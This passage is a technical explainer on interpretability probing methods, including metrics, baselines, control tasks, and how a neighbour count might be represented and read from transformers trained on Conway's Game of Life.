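| Cells in 1,000 boards | 3,689 | 12,650 | 18,974 | 16,264 | 8,713 | 2,987 | 640 | 78 | 4 |

Always answering 2 for a cell's live-neighbor count n is right 29.6 percent of the time on these boards. This majority-class baseline is the one to compare a probe's accuracy for n against, rather than the one in nine expected from uniform guessing. For a cell's next state in Life, always answering "dead" scores 65.7 percent.

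Accuracy mostly reflects how well the probe does on common values. A probe that got every count up to 4 right and every higher count wrong would still score 94.2 percent.

**Balanced accuracy** is the accuracy computed separately for each value of n, then averaged. That probe would drop to 56 percent, and always answering 2 would drop to 11 percent. But the few cells with n = 8, about 7 in 100,000, then count as much as all the cells with n = 2, so one or two errors on them can move the score by several points. A set of 200 test boards may contain no such cell. A researcher can generate denser boards to include more of them, but the network is then tested on boards unlike those it trained on. The same imbalance affects training, which is why *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) weighted the classes equally in the cross-entropy.

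**Exact match** requires every cell of a board to be right, so it magnifies small differences in accuracy per cell. If errors were independent, a probe with 99 percent accuracy per cell would get a 64-cell board right only 53 percent of the time. *The Geometry of Logic* reports that its network predicted 88.7 percent of 6×6 Life boards perfectly, compared with 80.5 percent for an ordinary transformer. Under the same assumption, those figures correspond to 99.7 and 99.4 percent of cells.

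**AUC**, which many papers write as AUROC, depends only on how the probe ranks examples, so it stayed high in the Sudoku network when accuracy at a fixed threshold collapsed. For rare values, AUC can be high even when most of the probe's positive predictions are wrong. A detector for n = 8 that caught every case and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other cells would have an AUC of at least 0.99, but it would raise about 150 false alarms for each real case.

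**R²** is the usual score for ridge regression. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations from the mean, so a probe that always predicts the average count, 2.4, scores 0. R² doesn't show how often the rounded prediction is right. The variance of n on these boards is 1.68, so an R² of 0.9 leaves errors with a standard deviation of 0.41. If the errors were normally distributed, rounding would give the correct count about 78 percent of the time.

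### Why training accuracy means little

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce without error. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Take p points in N dimensions and add one more. If some separating plane for the old points can pass through the new one, a tiny shift of that plane puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Making the plane pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of separable labellings obeys

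C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and the solution is

C(p, N) = 2 Σ binom(p − 1, i), summed over i from 0 to N − 1

The points must be in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. A bias acts as one extra coordinate that always equals 1. For the four corners of a square, with a bias, N is 3 and the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two are XOR and its reverse, the pattern that the black/white probes in Othello failed on.

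With 512 activation entries and a bias, N = 513. Exactly half of all labellings are separable at 2N = 1,026 points. That share falls sharply around this point, from more than 99.99 percent at 900 points to less than one in a million at 1,200. A researcher who trains a separate probe for each cell has one example per board, so with 900 boards the probe could almost certainly fit random binary labels perfectly. Past 1,026 points, a perfect fit to random labels becomes unlikely, but training accuracy can stay well above chance as more points are added.

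Real activations are often not in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) note in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that data on low-dimensional structures usually violate this assumption, and they prove that fewer labellings are then separable. At the embedding of a Life network, for example, 64 positions and two possible tokens allow only 128 different vectors. Cover's number is therefore an upper limit on what the probe can memorise. The researcher rarely knows how much lower the real limit is, so only held-out scores count as evidence.

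### Baselines from the data, the input and the architecture

Shuffling the labels is the simplest check after the majority-class baseline. The researcher permutes the training labels, leaves the test labels alone and refits the probe. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the activations, so the held-out score should fall to about the majority-class level. If it doesn't, there is a fault in the data or the scoring. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), non-linear probes for an object's colour seemed to succeed in six language models, but control probes did as well or better in all six. The score counted a prediction as correct if the true colour was among the probe's top ten answers, and there were only about eight colours.

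This check is easy to pass. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probed a language model for which of ten emotions a text described. Chance was 10.0 percent, and a probe with shuffled labels reached 10.6 percent. The best probe, at layer 11, reached 63.6 percent, 53 points above the shuffled-label result. But a probe on the raw token embeddings reached 54.5 percent, so the layers in between added only about nine points.

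The embedding baseline matters even more in Life, where a cell's own token already gives s. A perfect probe for s at layer 5 shows only that the first five layers have not erased it. They could have erased it, since *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) found that the current token became harder to read with depth in its language models.

The embedding probe can predict n with at most 29.6 percent accuracy on the random boards described above, because their cells are independent. If the board has real edges, position helps predict n, because a corner cell has only three neighbours and other edge cells have five. On an 8×8 board with edges, always answering 2 scores 29.4 percent, while giving the most likely count for each position scores 32.9 percent. If live cells cluster after the board has run for a few steps, the baseline rises further because s also helps predict n.

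An untrained copy of the network, with the same architecture but random weights, accounts for information that the embedding baseline misses, because random layers still move and mix the inputs. If attention weighted all positions equally, every activation vector would receive the average state of the board. On the random boards, that average alone explains an eighth of the variance in n, because eight of the 64 cells in it are neighbours. A probe with an R² of 0.12 would then have found nothing that the network learned in training.

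In Othello, this baseline helped rule out the possibility that the non-linear probes were themselves computing the board from the list of moves. Li and colleagues found that non-linear probes on an untrained network had an error rate of 25.4 percent at best, hardly better than the 26.7 percent for linear probes. Only on the trained network did the non-linear probes reach 1.7 percent.

One untrained copy gives no idea of how much such scores vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a dead fish whose brain scan seemed to show responses to photographs, recommends many copies and a formal test. If B randomised networks go through the same analysis, the p-value is

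p = (1 + number of them that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomized copies of the network, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, and running that many copies of a small Life network takes little compute. In one experiment, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of a trained language model, but no layer stood out from the same layer in 100 random versions. In another, ridge probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places, and the random versions kept the trained embeddings and scrambled only the layers. R² was about 0.45 at the embeddings and about 0.38 after the scrambled layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the scrambled ones, though by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance.

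### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffled labels cannot show whether a probe has memorised something useful, because memorising noise doesn't help on the test set. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised random labels that a probe can learn. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

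A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes had nearly the same accuracy on parts of speech, but the non-linear one could have got most of its score by memorising a word list. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points. Stronger weight penalties and smaller hidden layers could also raise the selectivity of non-linear probes. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off inputs during training, did not reliably raise it.

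Later papers often use "selectivity" for a simpler comparison. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) studied looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. The prompt listed the links of a 16-node cycle in scrambled order, and the model had to name the node a given number of steps from a starting node. They used softmax probes to predict every node along the way, after every layer, at the token just before the answer. They used 4,000 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, though some of their results come from an earlier split in which questions from the same prompt could appear in both sets. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy minus that of a probe trained on shuffled labels, and called a node decodable where selectivity was at least 0.5.

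In a network that ran a four-layer block eight times, successive nodes passed the threshold a few layers apart. In an ordinary 32-layer network that also solved the task, every node after the first passed it between layers 26 and 30. Probes on an untrained looped network stayed within 0.008 of chance, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the pattern. Chance accuracy was 1/16, or about 0.06, and the shuffled-label probes never exceeded 0.19, so the threshold selectivity of 0.5 corresponds to a real accuracy between about 0.56 and 0.69. This threshold is a convention, and a node that the probe identified correctly half the time, eight times the chance rate, would count as absent. The full curves are therefore more informative than the crossing points.

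Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raised a more basic objection to control tasks in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that trains a prefix of vectors so that the language model GPT-2 itself outputs the part of speech. They ran all three on the trained model and on a copy with random weights. The table gives accuracy in percent, with selectivity for the trained model.

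| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: control | Selectivity | Untrained: real tags | Untrained: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Non-linear probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the untrained model, prompting barely beat the 12.6 percent from always guessing the most common tag. This suggests that prompting learns the least by itself, although its selectivity makes it appear to memorise the most. The control scores also fell for every method when the weights were random, so they depend on the network as well as on the probe's ability to memorise.

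Hewitt and Liang saw a similar effect in ELMo, where probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggested that word identity was easier to read from the first layer. A control score therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, and low selectivity may mean only that the network keeps its inputs easy to identify.

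The idea must be adapted for Life, which has only two tokens to label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two controls based on position. The first gives each position one fixed random label, which shows how much a probe can gain from knowing the position. The second shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position, which shows whether the probe can tell those examples apart. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, which in Life would mean pairing each board with another board's counts. In a bracket-matching task, the control probes scored about 24 percent, as expected from position alone, and the real probes scored 100 percent.

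The closest counterpart to Hewitt and Liang's control would assign a random label to each of the 512 possible 3×3 blocks. A probe's score on this control would depend heavily on how the network stores the block. If every block had its own activation vector and all 512 were linearly independent, a linear probe could fit any labels, and selectivity would be zero. If the vectors instead varied along nine directions, one for each cell, a linear probe could still recover n by adding up eight of them, but it would fail on most random labels. Testing on new boards doesn't separate these cases, since a few thousand boards contain nearly every block. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) handled the same problem for short word sequences by keeping the sequences in the training data out of the test data. In Life, a researcher could train the probe on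 cells with 400 of the blocks, then test it on cells from other boards with the remaining 112.

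## Probing a number: the neighbour count in the Game of Life

plugyawn singled out the neighbour count n as something the Interfere network did not represent cleanly. A count is harder to probe than a yes-or-no fact such as "alive", because activations can hold it in several forms, and a probe that reads one form perfectly can fail on another. The calculations below use the same random boards as before, with each cell alive with probability 0.3.

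### How attention can produce a count

Suppose that, at the position where the network predicts a cell's next state, one attention head gives each of the eight neighbours a weight of 1/8 and every other token a weight of zero. The head applies the same matrix to every neighbour's activation vector. In the first layer this yields a vector v₁ for a live neighbour and v₀ for a dead one, apart from a contribution from the neighbour's position. The weighted sum is

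(n/8)v₁ + (1 − n/8)v₀ = v₀ + (n/8)(v₁ − v₀)

Each additional live neighbour moves the output by one eighth of v₁ − v₀. The nine possible counts therefore lie at equal intervals on a straight line, and the direction v₁ − v₀ encodes n. The neighbours' positions add a vector that doesn't depend on their states, so they shift the line without changing its direction.

If the head also attends to the cell itself, with a weight of 1/9 on each cell of the 3×3 block, its output tracks n + s, where s is the cell's own state. A linear probe can still recover n by subtracting s, as long as s remains readable elsewhere in the residual stream.

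Unequal weights can distort the spacing between counts. If live neighbours get four times the weight of dead ones, the output is still on the line between v₀ and v₁, but 4n/(8 + 3n) of the way along it. The step from two neighbours to three then covers 13 percent of the line, and the step from seven to eight only 3 percent, so noise would make the high counts hard to tell apart first. A network could learn such weights without losing any accuracy, because the rules of Life give the same result for seven neighbours as for eight.

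### Three probes on one line

In the case with equal weights, let x be the projection onto the encoding direction, shifted and scaled so that x = n. Ridge regression with almost no weight penalty then fits ŷ = x, with an R² of 1.

A nine-way softmax also works, although each of its nine scores can only be a linear function of x. Give count k the score

kx − k²/2 = x²/2 − (x − k)²/2

The term x²/2 is the same for every k, so the integer nearest to x gets the highest score. At x = 3, the counts 2, 3 and 4 score 4, 4.5 and 4. The probe's top answer is correct, but its probability is only 40 percent. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises that to 99 percent. A strong penalty on the weights prevents such large scores, so a softmax probe for a count can have a high cross-entropy even when all its answers are correct.

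A yes-or-no probe for "exactly 3" fails on the same activations. Its score wx + b can only rise or only fall as x grows, so it predicts "yes" on one side of a single threshold, but the correct answer is "no" both below and above 3. Logistic regression on these boards gives about w = 0.50 and b = −2.36, which assigns a probability of 30 percent to cells with three live neighbours and 83 percent to cells with eight. The probe therefore predicts "yes" only for cells with five or more live neighbours and is right 68.8 percent of the time, less often than a probe that always predicts "no" (74.6 percent).

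Moving the threshold helps only a little: the best choice, "yes" from three neighbours upwards, is right 80.6 percent of the time. The count is perfectly readable, but no single threshold can separate 3 from both the lower and the higher counts. The AUC of 0.74 could therefore be mistaken for a weak but genuine trace of the feature. In the Sudoku network, by contrast, a high AUC showed that the direction was good and the threshold was misplaced.

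Representing the eight neighbours along eight separate directions would not help the linear "exactly 3" probe either. Any linear probe's score, averaged over all arrangements with the same count n, is a linear function of n. A perfect "exactly 3" probe would need this average to be negative at 2 and 4 but positive at 3, which is impossible because the value at 3 is midway between the other two. Software that fits a nine-way classifier as nine separate yes-or-no probes has the same problem for every count from 1 to 7.

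### The next state needs a non-linear step

A linear probe also cannot read the next state from s and n, even if both are perfectly readable. Its score is αs + βn + γ, which for live cells must be positive at n = 2 and n = 3, and negative at n = 1 and n = 4. But the scores at 1 and 4 have the same sum as the scores at 2 and 3, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions. The next state should therefore become linearly readable only after a non-linear step, most obviously the MLP that follows the attention head.

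A probe can score quite well even before that step. The rule "alive if n + s is at least 3" is correct for every cell with up to three live neighbours and wrong for every cell with four or more. It is right 80.6 percent of the time on these boards, the most that any linear rule in s and n can achieve, compared with 65.7 percent for always answering "dead". If the activations hold s and n in this simple form, a next-state probe has to score clearly above 81 percent to be evidence that the network has applied the Game of Life rule.

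One squared term is enough to finish the job. A cell is alive at the next step exactly when

(n + s/2 − 3)² < 1/2

The left side is 0 for a dead cell with three live neighbours, 1/4 for a live cell with two or three, and at least 1 in every other case. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, tested whether this kind of match makes training easier. They trained convolutional networks of about the minimum size with different activation functions, the non-linear functions that a network applies to each unit's input. The networks learned Life in all 128 runs with a learnable second-degree polynomial, in 15 of 16 runs with plain squaring, and in none of 16 runs with ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU networks failed even though suitable weights exist.

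These results concern how easily a network learns the rule, not how a trained transformer represents it. Interfere's MLPs use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Ahmed and Davis did not test GELU, but SiLU, which has a very similar shape, did as well as squaring in their experiment, so there is no reason to think that GELU held the Interfere network back.

### How much of the count Life requires

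Gilpin (2020), in *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, worked out an exact network for Life by hand. Its first layer passes on s and makes four thresholded copies of the count:

r₁ = max(n − 1, 0), r₂ = max(n − 2, 0), r₃ = max(n − 3, 0), r₄ = max(n − 4, 0)

Two units then combine them, each followed by a ReLU:

A = (4/3)r₂ − (8/3)r₃ − (1/3)r₄ − 1/3

B = (3/2)s + (5/4)r₁ − 5r₂ − (1/4)r₃ − (1/4)r₄ − 7/4

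With three live neighbours, r₂ is 1 and r₃ and r₄ are 0, so A = 1. For any other count, A is negative and the ReLU turns it into 0. B is 1 for a live cell with two live neighbours and negative otherwise. The next state is the sum of the two ReLU outputs.

All four copies are zero for n = 0 and n = 1. Gilpin points out that the network does not need to distinguish these two counts, since the cell is dead at the next step either way. Life requires only four groups of counts: fewer than two, two, three, and four or more.

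This seems to support plugyawn's suggestion that the exact count was hard to read because thresholds matter more, though Gilpin's first layer preserves nearly all of the count. The copy r₁ equals n − 1 for every count from 1 to 8, so a linear probe there can read those counts exactly. The higher counts merge only in the next layer. Even then, a transformer may still hold the count, because what an attention head writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

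The suggestion also implies specific probe scores. If a network kept only the four groups, the best nine-way probe would predict 1, 2, 3 and 4 for them and be right 88.4 percent of the time. Ridge regression would reach an R² of 0.93. The probe would mistake zeros for ones and fives for fours, but would never confuse twos with threes. A table of true against predicted counts would show this pattern.

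Gilpin's trained networks give some reason to doubt that such merging happens by itself. He trained 2,560 convolutional networks of 12 layers, each on a different rule that assigned an outcome to each of the 512 possible 3×3 blocks, and recorded which units were active for each block. Across the whole network, these patterns had an entropy of about 9 bits, so practically every block had its own pattern. This held even for a rule under which every cell dies, where all the blocks could have shared one. Later layers did merge blocks, more so for simpler rules, and weight penalties or dropout reduced the number of distinct patterns.

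Distinct patterns don't guarantee that a linear probe can recover the count, and these networks had no residual stream. Still, the networks kept many distinctions that their rules did not require.

### The eighteen rule bits

A second problem with the threshold explanation is that plugyawn trained the Interfere network on several variants of Life. The number of rule bits, 18, suggests that there are nine for birth and nine for survival. If so, birth bit n gives the next state of a dead cell with n live neighbours, and any count can matter.

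HighLife, one of the variants that Gilpin mentions, adds birth on six neighbours to the ordinary rules, so a network that runs it must also separate six from five and seven. If the bits of a rule were random, any two counts would lead to different outcomes for a dead cell under half of the rules, and a network that merged them would often make mistakes.

To select the right bit, a network could build an indicator for each count k out of thresholded copies like Gilpin's:

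max(n − k + 1, 0) − 2 max(n − k, 0) + max(n − k − 1, 0)

This equals 1 when n = k and 0 for every other count. In a network that works this way, yes-or-no probes for exact counts should fail just after attention and succeed after the MLP. So the exact count would be easier to find than in a network trained on Life alone.

Knowing which rules were used in training would help to explain a weak probe. If plugyawn used only a few variants, some counts may have led to the same outcome under all of them, and the network could have merged those counts without making errors. If no two counts led to the same outcome under every rule, a weak probe needs another explanation.

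### Other causes of a weak count probe

Several faults and several genuine ways of encoding the count can produce a low score, and they produce different patterns in the results. The figures in the table are for the random boards described above, with no other noise.

| Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The count is at another token position | Probe every layer at the cell's own token and at the position of the prediction | In a causal network, R² of at most 0.5 at the cell's own token and near 1 at the other position |
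| The labels are off by one cell | Relabel with the count of the next cell in the row | R² rises from 0.25 to 1 |
| The probe asks for one exact count | Fit ridge regression and a nine-way softmax to the same vectors | Both succeed |
| High counts are rare | Score each count separately, then refit with equal class weights | Errors are mostly above four, and refitting reduces them |
| The network holds the neighbours separately | Train one probe per neighbour | Each neighbour is readable, and so is n, unless some neighbours are missing |
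| Count and state share one number | Fit live and dead cells separately | R² rises from as little as 0.07 to 1 |
| The counts lie on a curve | Compare ridge regression with the softmax | The softmax does much better |

The first row follows from the order of the tokens. In a causal network, a cell's own position has information about only four of the cell's eight neighbours. Those four account for half the variance of n, and the best guess at the exact count based on them is right 41 percent of the time. It is unclear whether this limit applies to Interfere. The README describes the network as causal but also mentions masked tokens and attention "restricted to prefix when predicting", which may mean that all the tokens of the current board can exchange information.

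It is easy to shift the labels by mistake in networks that predict one token after another. At each cell's token, Kazemian and colleagues' networks predict the next cell in the row, so the activation vector at that position must also contain information about the next cell's neighbourhood. Two adjacent cells in Life share four neighbours, so one cell's neighbour count explains a quarter of the variance in the other's.

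A linear probe can read n just as well when the eight neighbours' states are stored in separate directions, because it can add them up. If one neighbour is missing, the probe's R² falls to 0.875 and it gets the exact count right 70 percent of the time. Probes for individual neighbours can be used to distinguish separate storage from an average. If a head has written only n, each of these probes has an R² of only 0.125, the neighbour's one-eighth share of the total.

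*Neural Cellular Automata and Recurrent Architectures*, by shonczinner, gives a worked example of a code that combines the neighbour count n and the cell's state s in one number. A filter multiplies the centre cell by 10 and adds the neighbours, which gives S = n + 10s. The next state is 1 if S is 3, 12 or 13. S determines both n and s, but a linear regression for n on S alone reaches an R² of only 0.07, because most of the variation in S comes from the cell's own state. Fitting the live and dead cells separately removes that variation, much as splitting the data by turn resolved the XOR in Othello.

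A probe may make errors on high neighbour counts because those counts are rare or because the network merges them. Counts of zero help to distinguish these causes. Nearly 6 percent of cells on these boards have no live neighbours, which is plenty for training, so a probe that still confuses 0 and 1 suggests merging. Testing on denser boards gives further evidence, as long as the network still predicts the next state correctly there.

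### Counts in trained transformers

In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger montebicyclelo trained a transformer with a single attention layer to run Life, and defended the result in a discussion on the news site frontpage. The attention weights came to resemble an average over each cell's 3×3 block. After the attention layer, linear probes could read both the neighbour count and the cell's previous state, and a classifier layer then produced the next state. The derivation above predicts this arrangement. montebicyclelo reported no probe scores in the discussion, so the accuracy of the probes is unknown.

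Critics in the discussion objected that an attention pattern and a run of correct boards don't prove that the network computes the rule. montebicyclelo extended the test to 10,000 boards for 100 steps each, without an error. A further experiment replaced the learned attention with an exact 3×3 average. The predicted next state of a cell then depended only on the 3×3 block around it, and the trained network got every possible block right. The same check can't prove that the network with learned attention computes the rule, because the attention weights may vary with a cell's position and with the rest of the board.

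A learned attention pattern can be slightly wrong and still support a perfect readout. When the head averages over nine cells, adding one live cell raises the average by 1/9. If the head weights the nine cells equally and less than 1/18 of its attention (5.6 percent) goes to other cells, the average can't cross the midpoint between two totals.

Kazemian and colleagues probed for the full arrangement of the neighbourhood, which matters in their automata because a rule may treat 110 and 011 differently. Three cells in a row have 8 possible arrangements with two states and 27 with three states, and a cross of five two-state cells has 32. They trained softmax probes after the embedding and after each attention and MLP step. They tested the probes on data from rules not used in training, so a probe could not succeed by learning patterns specific to one rule.

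They compared two designs. The first had a separate attention head for each cell it needed to collect and no MLP in the first layer. Its arrangement became linearly readable right after the first attention step. The second had a single head followed by an MLP, and the arrangement became linearly readable only after that MLP. Both predicted at least 99.99 percent of cells correctly under deterministic rules they had not trained on. A researcher who probed both designs only after the first attention step could conclude that only the first had gathered the neighbourhood, even though the two perform equally well.

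In both designs, the prediction became readable after the second layer's attention, before the second MLP. This qualifies the expectation that the next state appears after an MLP. Attention is also non-linear when its weights depend on the tokens' contents, and here it selected earlier cases with the same neighbourhood and copied their outcome.

Kazemian and colleagues did not test Life. With their layout, Life's 3×3 neighbourhood would require twelve separate heads, nine for the cell's own block and three more for the next cell's, while a single averaging head would be enough for n. This makes separate storage less likely in a Life network but still possible, and the eight individual probes would detect it.

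### Counts on a curve

The averaging head puts its counts on a straight line, but some language models don't represent counts this way. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model must track the number of characters since the last line break. A linear regression fitted after layer 1 predicted this number with an R² of 0.985.

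To check whether the count lay along a single direction, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. The averages formed a twisting curve. It took six principal components to capture 95 percent of their variance, whereas one would capture all of it if they lay on a line. Regression still succeeded because it only needs some direction along which the count rises steadily, and a curve can have one.

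They also trained a 150-way softmax probe, which had a typical error of 5 characters. This agrees with the R² of 0.985, which would leave errors of about 5.3 if the counts were spread evenly, with a standard deviation of 43. For neighbour counts in Life, the same R² would leave errors of 0.16, and rounding would give the exact count about 99.8 percent of the time. Interpreting an R² therefore requires knowing the range of the count.

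Gurnee and colleagues attribute the curve to the large number of counts. Placing 150 counts on a straight line would require either very long activation vectors or very small steps between neighbouring counts. Long vectors help little, because normalisation rescales them before each layer. A curve through several dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while the vectors stay about the same length.

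Individual heads in the first layer contributed nearly straight pieces, and the curve came from their sum. In a simplified example, suppose one head's output moves in one direction as the count goes from 0 to 4, then stays fixed. A second head's output moves in another direction as the count goes from 4 to 8. Each output follows a straight line, but their sum bends where the count is 4.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar shape in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Regression for the character count worked best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86, and got worse in later layers, so plugyawn's observation that later layers were not consistently easier to read is not unusual. Three principal components held 96.8 percent of the variance of the averages, which followed a helix. As the count grew, the averages turned in two components and rose almost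 steadily along the third. A linear regression can use this rise to estimate the count.

If the nine neighbour counts were equally common and evenly spaced around a circle, no direction would track the count linearly, and ridge regression would reach an R² of only 0.64. A nine-way softmax probe would still classify every count correctly. A yes-or-no probe for "exactly 3" would also be perfect, because a straight line can separate any one of the points on a circle from the rest. A probe's success on an exact count therefore doesn't prove that the network has a dedicated detector for it, since a curved arrangement of the counts would give the same result.

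The curvature of a Life network's representation of the neighbour count is easy to measure. The researcher averages the activation vectors for each count and takes the differences between successive averages. If the averages lie on a straight line, successive differences point the same way and have a cosine similarity of 1. If they are nine evenly spaced points on a circle, each difference is turned 40 degrees from the previous one, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.77. The test boards should include dense ones so that the rarest counts appear often enough, because otherwise noise in their averages will look like curvature.

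A strong curve would be somewhat surprising because the neighbour count takes only nine values. Gurnee and colleagues found that two components captured 92 percent of the variance for the number of characters remaining on the line, which they measured up to 40. They made little progress with probes at first, and later concluded that they had been probing for quantities other than those the model represents cleanly. In Life, the 3×3 average makes n + s an obvious alternative to n. If a network kept only that sum, regression would reach an R² of 1 for n + s and 0.89 for n.

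## What a successful probe shows and what it leaves open

Suppose a probe predicts the neighbour count n correctly for 99 percent of held-out cells, and the probes on shuffled labels, on the embedding and on untrained networks all do much worse. Lee and colleagues give a formula for what this establishes. If h(x) is the activation vector for input x and y(x) is the feature, there are weights W and a bias b for which

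E[loss(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

where E is the average over a stated distribution of inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, ε is 0.01 here. So on boards like the test boards, a weighted sum of the activations recovers n, or something correlated with n, 99 times out of 100.

The formula can hold even when n accounts for almost none of the variation in the activations, when the network tracks a different quantity that happens to rise and fall with n, or when the network breaks the rules of its world.

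### Rich activations make many facts readable

If a layer computes enough different functions of its input, a linear probe can combine them into almost anything, even if nobody has trained the layer. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state this as a proposition about random features, meaning fixed random functions of the input such as cosines of random weighted sums. Suppose that each of k facts equals a weighted average over all the possible random functions. Let K be the largest value that any of these functions can take, and R a bound on the typical size of the weights. If a network has

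d ≥ kK²R²/(εδ)

random features, then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a linear readout that recovers all k facts with a total mean squared error of at most ε. The proof replaces the average over all the possible functions with an average over the d functions that the network happens to have. As in an opinion poll, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

In Life, a linear probe can fit any function of a cell's 3×3 block if the 512 possible blocks have linearly independent activation vectors. An untrained layer that computed 512 random cosines of the nine cells would almost certainly meet that condition, and the Interfere network's activation vectors have exactly 512 entries. Real untrained transformers don't isolate the block as cleanly as that layer would, so the untrained baseline is still worth measuring.

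Kutluozen and colleagues then built a simulation in which they knew the ground truth. They drew two numbers at random from a square, passed them through 256 fixed random cosines, and fed the result to a small network with one hidden layer. They left some networks untrained and trained others to output the two numbers through a linear readout. Once the untrained networks were about 100 units wide, their forward R², the ordinary score of a linear probe, approached 1 and no longer distinguished them from the trained ones.

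A regression in the opposite direction could. It predicts the activation vector h from the features y, and its score is the variance share:

variance share = 1 − E‖h − Wy − μ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

W and μ are the weights and constants that make the numerator as small as possible. Kutluozen and colleagues call this quantity reverse predictivity. In the untrained networks it levelled off near 0.2, so about four fifths of the variation in the activations had no linear relation to the two numbers. At a width of 1,024, trained networks had a variance share of 0.99 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.78 without it. Forward R² was 1.000 in both cases. The suggested explanation is that a readout needs large weights to recover a feature that barely changes the activations, so weight decay favours networks in which the feature accounts for more of the variance.

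A probe can read a feature perfectly even when the feature accounts for a small share of the activation variance. Suppose a cell's state moves the activation vector by 3u, as in the earlier example, and 30 percent of cells are alive. The variance along u is 9 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.89. If each of the other 511 directions has a variance of 0.1 unrelated to the cell's state, those directions add 51.1, and "alive" accounts for 1.89/52.99, or 3.6 percent, of the total. A probe that uses only the projection onto u still classifies the cell correctly every time.

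The share also has a ceiling, because the predictions of a regression from r independent numbers can vary along at most r directions, so they can't explain more variance than the top r principal components contain. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report the share as a fraction of that ceiling. They tested DINOv3, a pretrained image network, on drawn scenes described by 12 position coordinates. In one drawing style, the coordinates explained 0.21 of the variance, which was 35 percent of the 0.61 ceiling. An untrained copy reached 5 percent.

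Averaged over two drawing styles, the forward R² for the same coordinates was 0.88 in the pretrained network and 0.33 in the untrained copy. But that comparison used one fixed ridge penalty for both, which lowers the untrained network's R² more because its activations vary less. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained copy's R² rose to 0.66. An untrained baseline therefore needs a separately tuned penalty, or its R² will be too low for a fair comparison.

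Readability and variance share can move in opposite directions. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while the variance share fell from 0.26 to 0.17. On two of three standard image benchmarks, the pretrained network was easier to read than its untrained copy but had a lower variance share. A high share doesn't prove learning, because the untrained activations on those two benchmarks varied along only a few directions, so a few features could easily account for much of the variance.

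Kutluozen and colleagues also point out that their measure gives a low score to a feature that the network encodes faithfully along a curve. If the activations contained only the circle of nine neighbour counts from the earlier example, a linear regression from n would explain just 32 percent of their variance. Replacing n with nine yes-or-no labels, one for each count, would raise the share to 100 percent. In their own results, the choice of coding determined whether the pretrained network or the untrained copy had the larger share of variance explained in two of six pairings of a network with a benchmark.

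### When the probe reads a proxy

A probe can score well by reading a quantity that merely correlates with the one it was trained to predict. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that even when the two classes were the same size, accurate linear classifiers often relied heavily on features that predicted the concept but weren't necessary for it.

Local density is an obvious proxy for the neighbour count n in Life. After a random board has run for a while, its live cells form clusters separated by empty space, and a cell in a dense area tends to have many live neighbours. A network whose attention spread a little too widely could end up representing only T, the number of live cells in the 5×5 block around each cell. On boards with independent cells, T explains 8/25, or 32 percent, of the variance in n, because eight of the 25 cells are the neighbours.

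Now suppose an evolved board consists of large patches, half with density 0.05 and half with density 0.45, and that cells are independent within each patch. T then explains 79 percent. The network is the same in both cases, but someone who tested only evolved boards could easily mistake T for a slightly noisy count.

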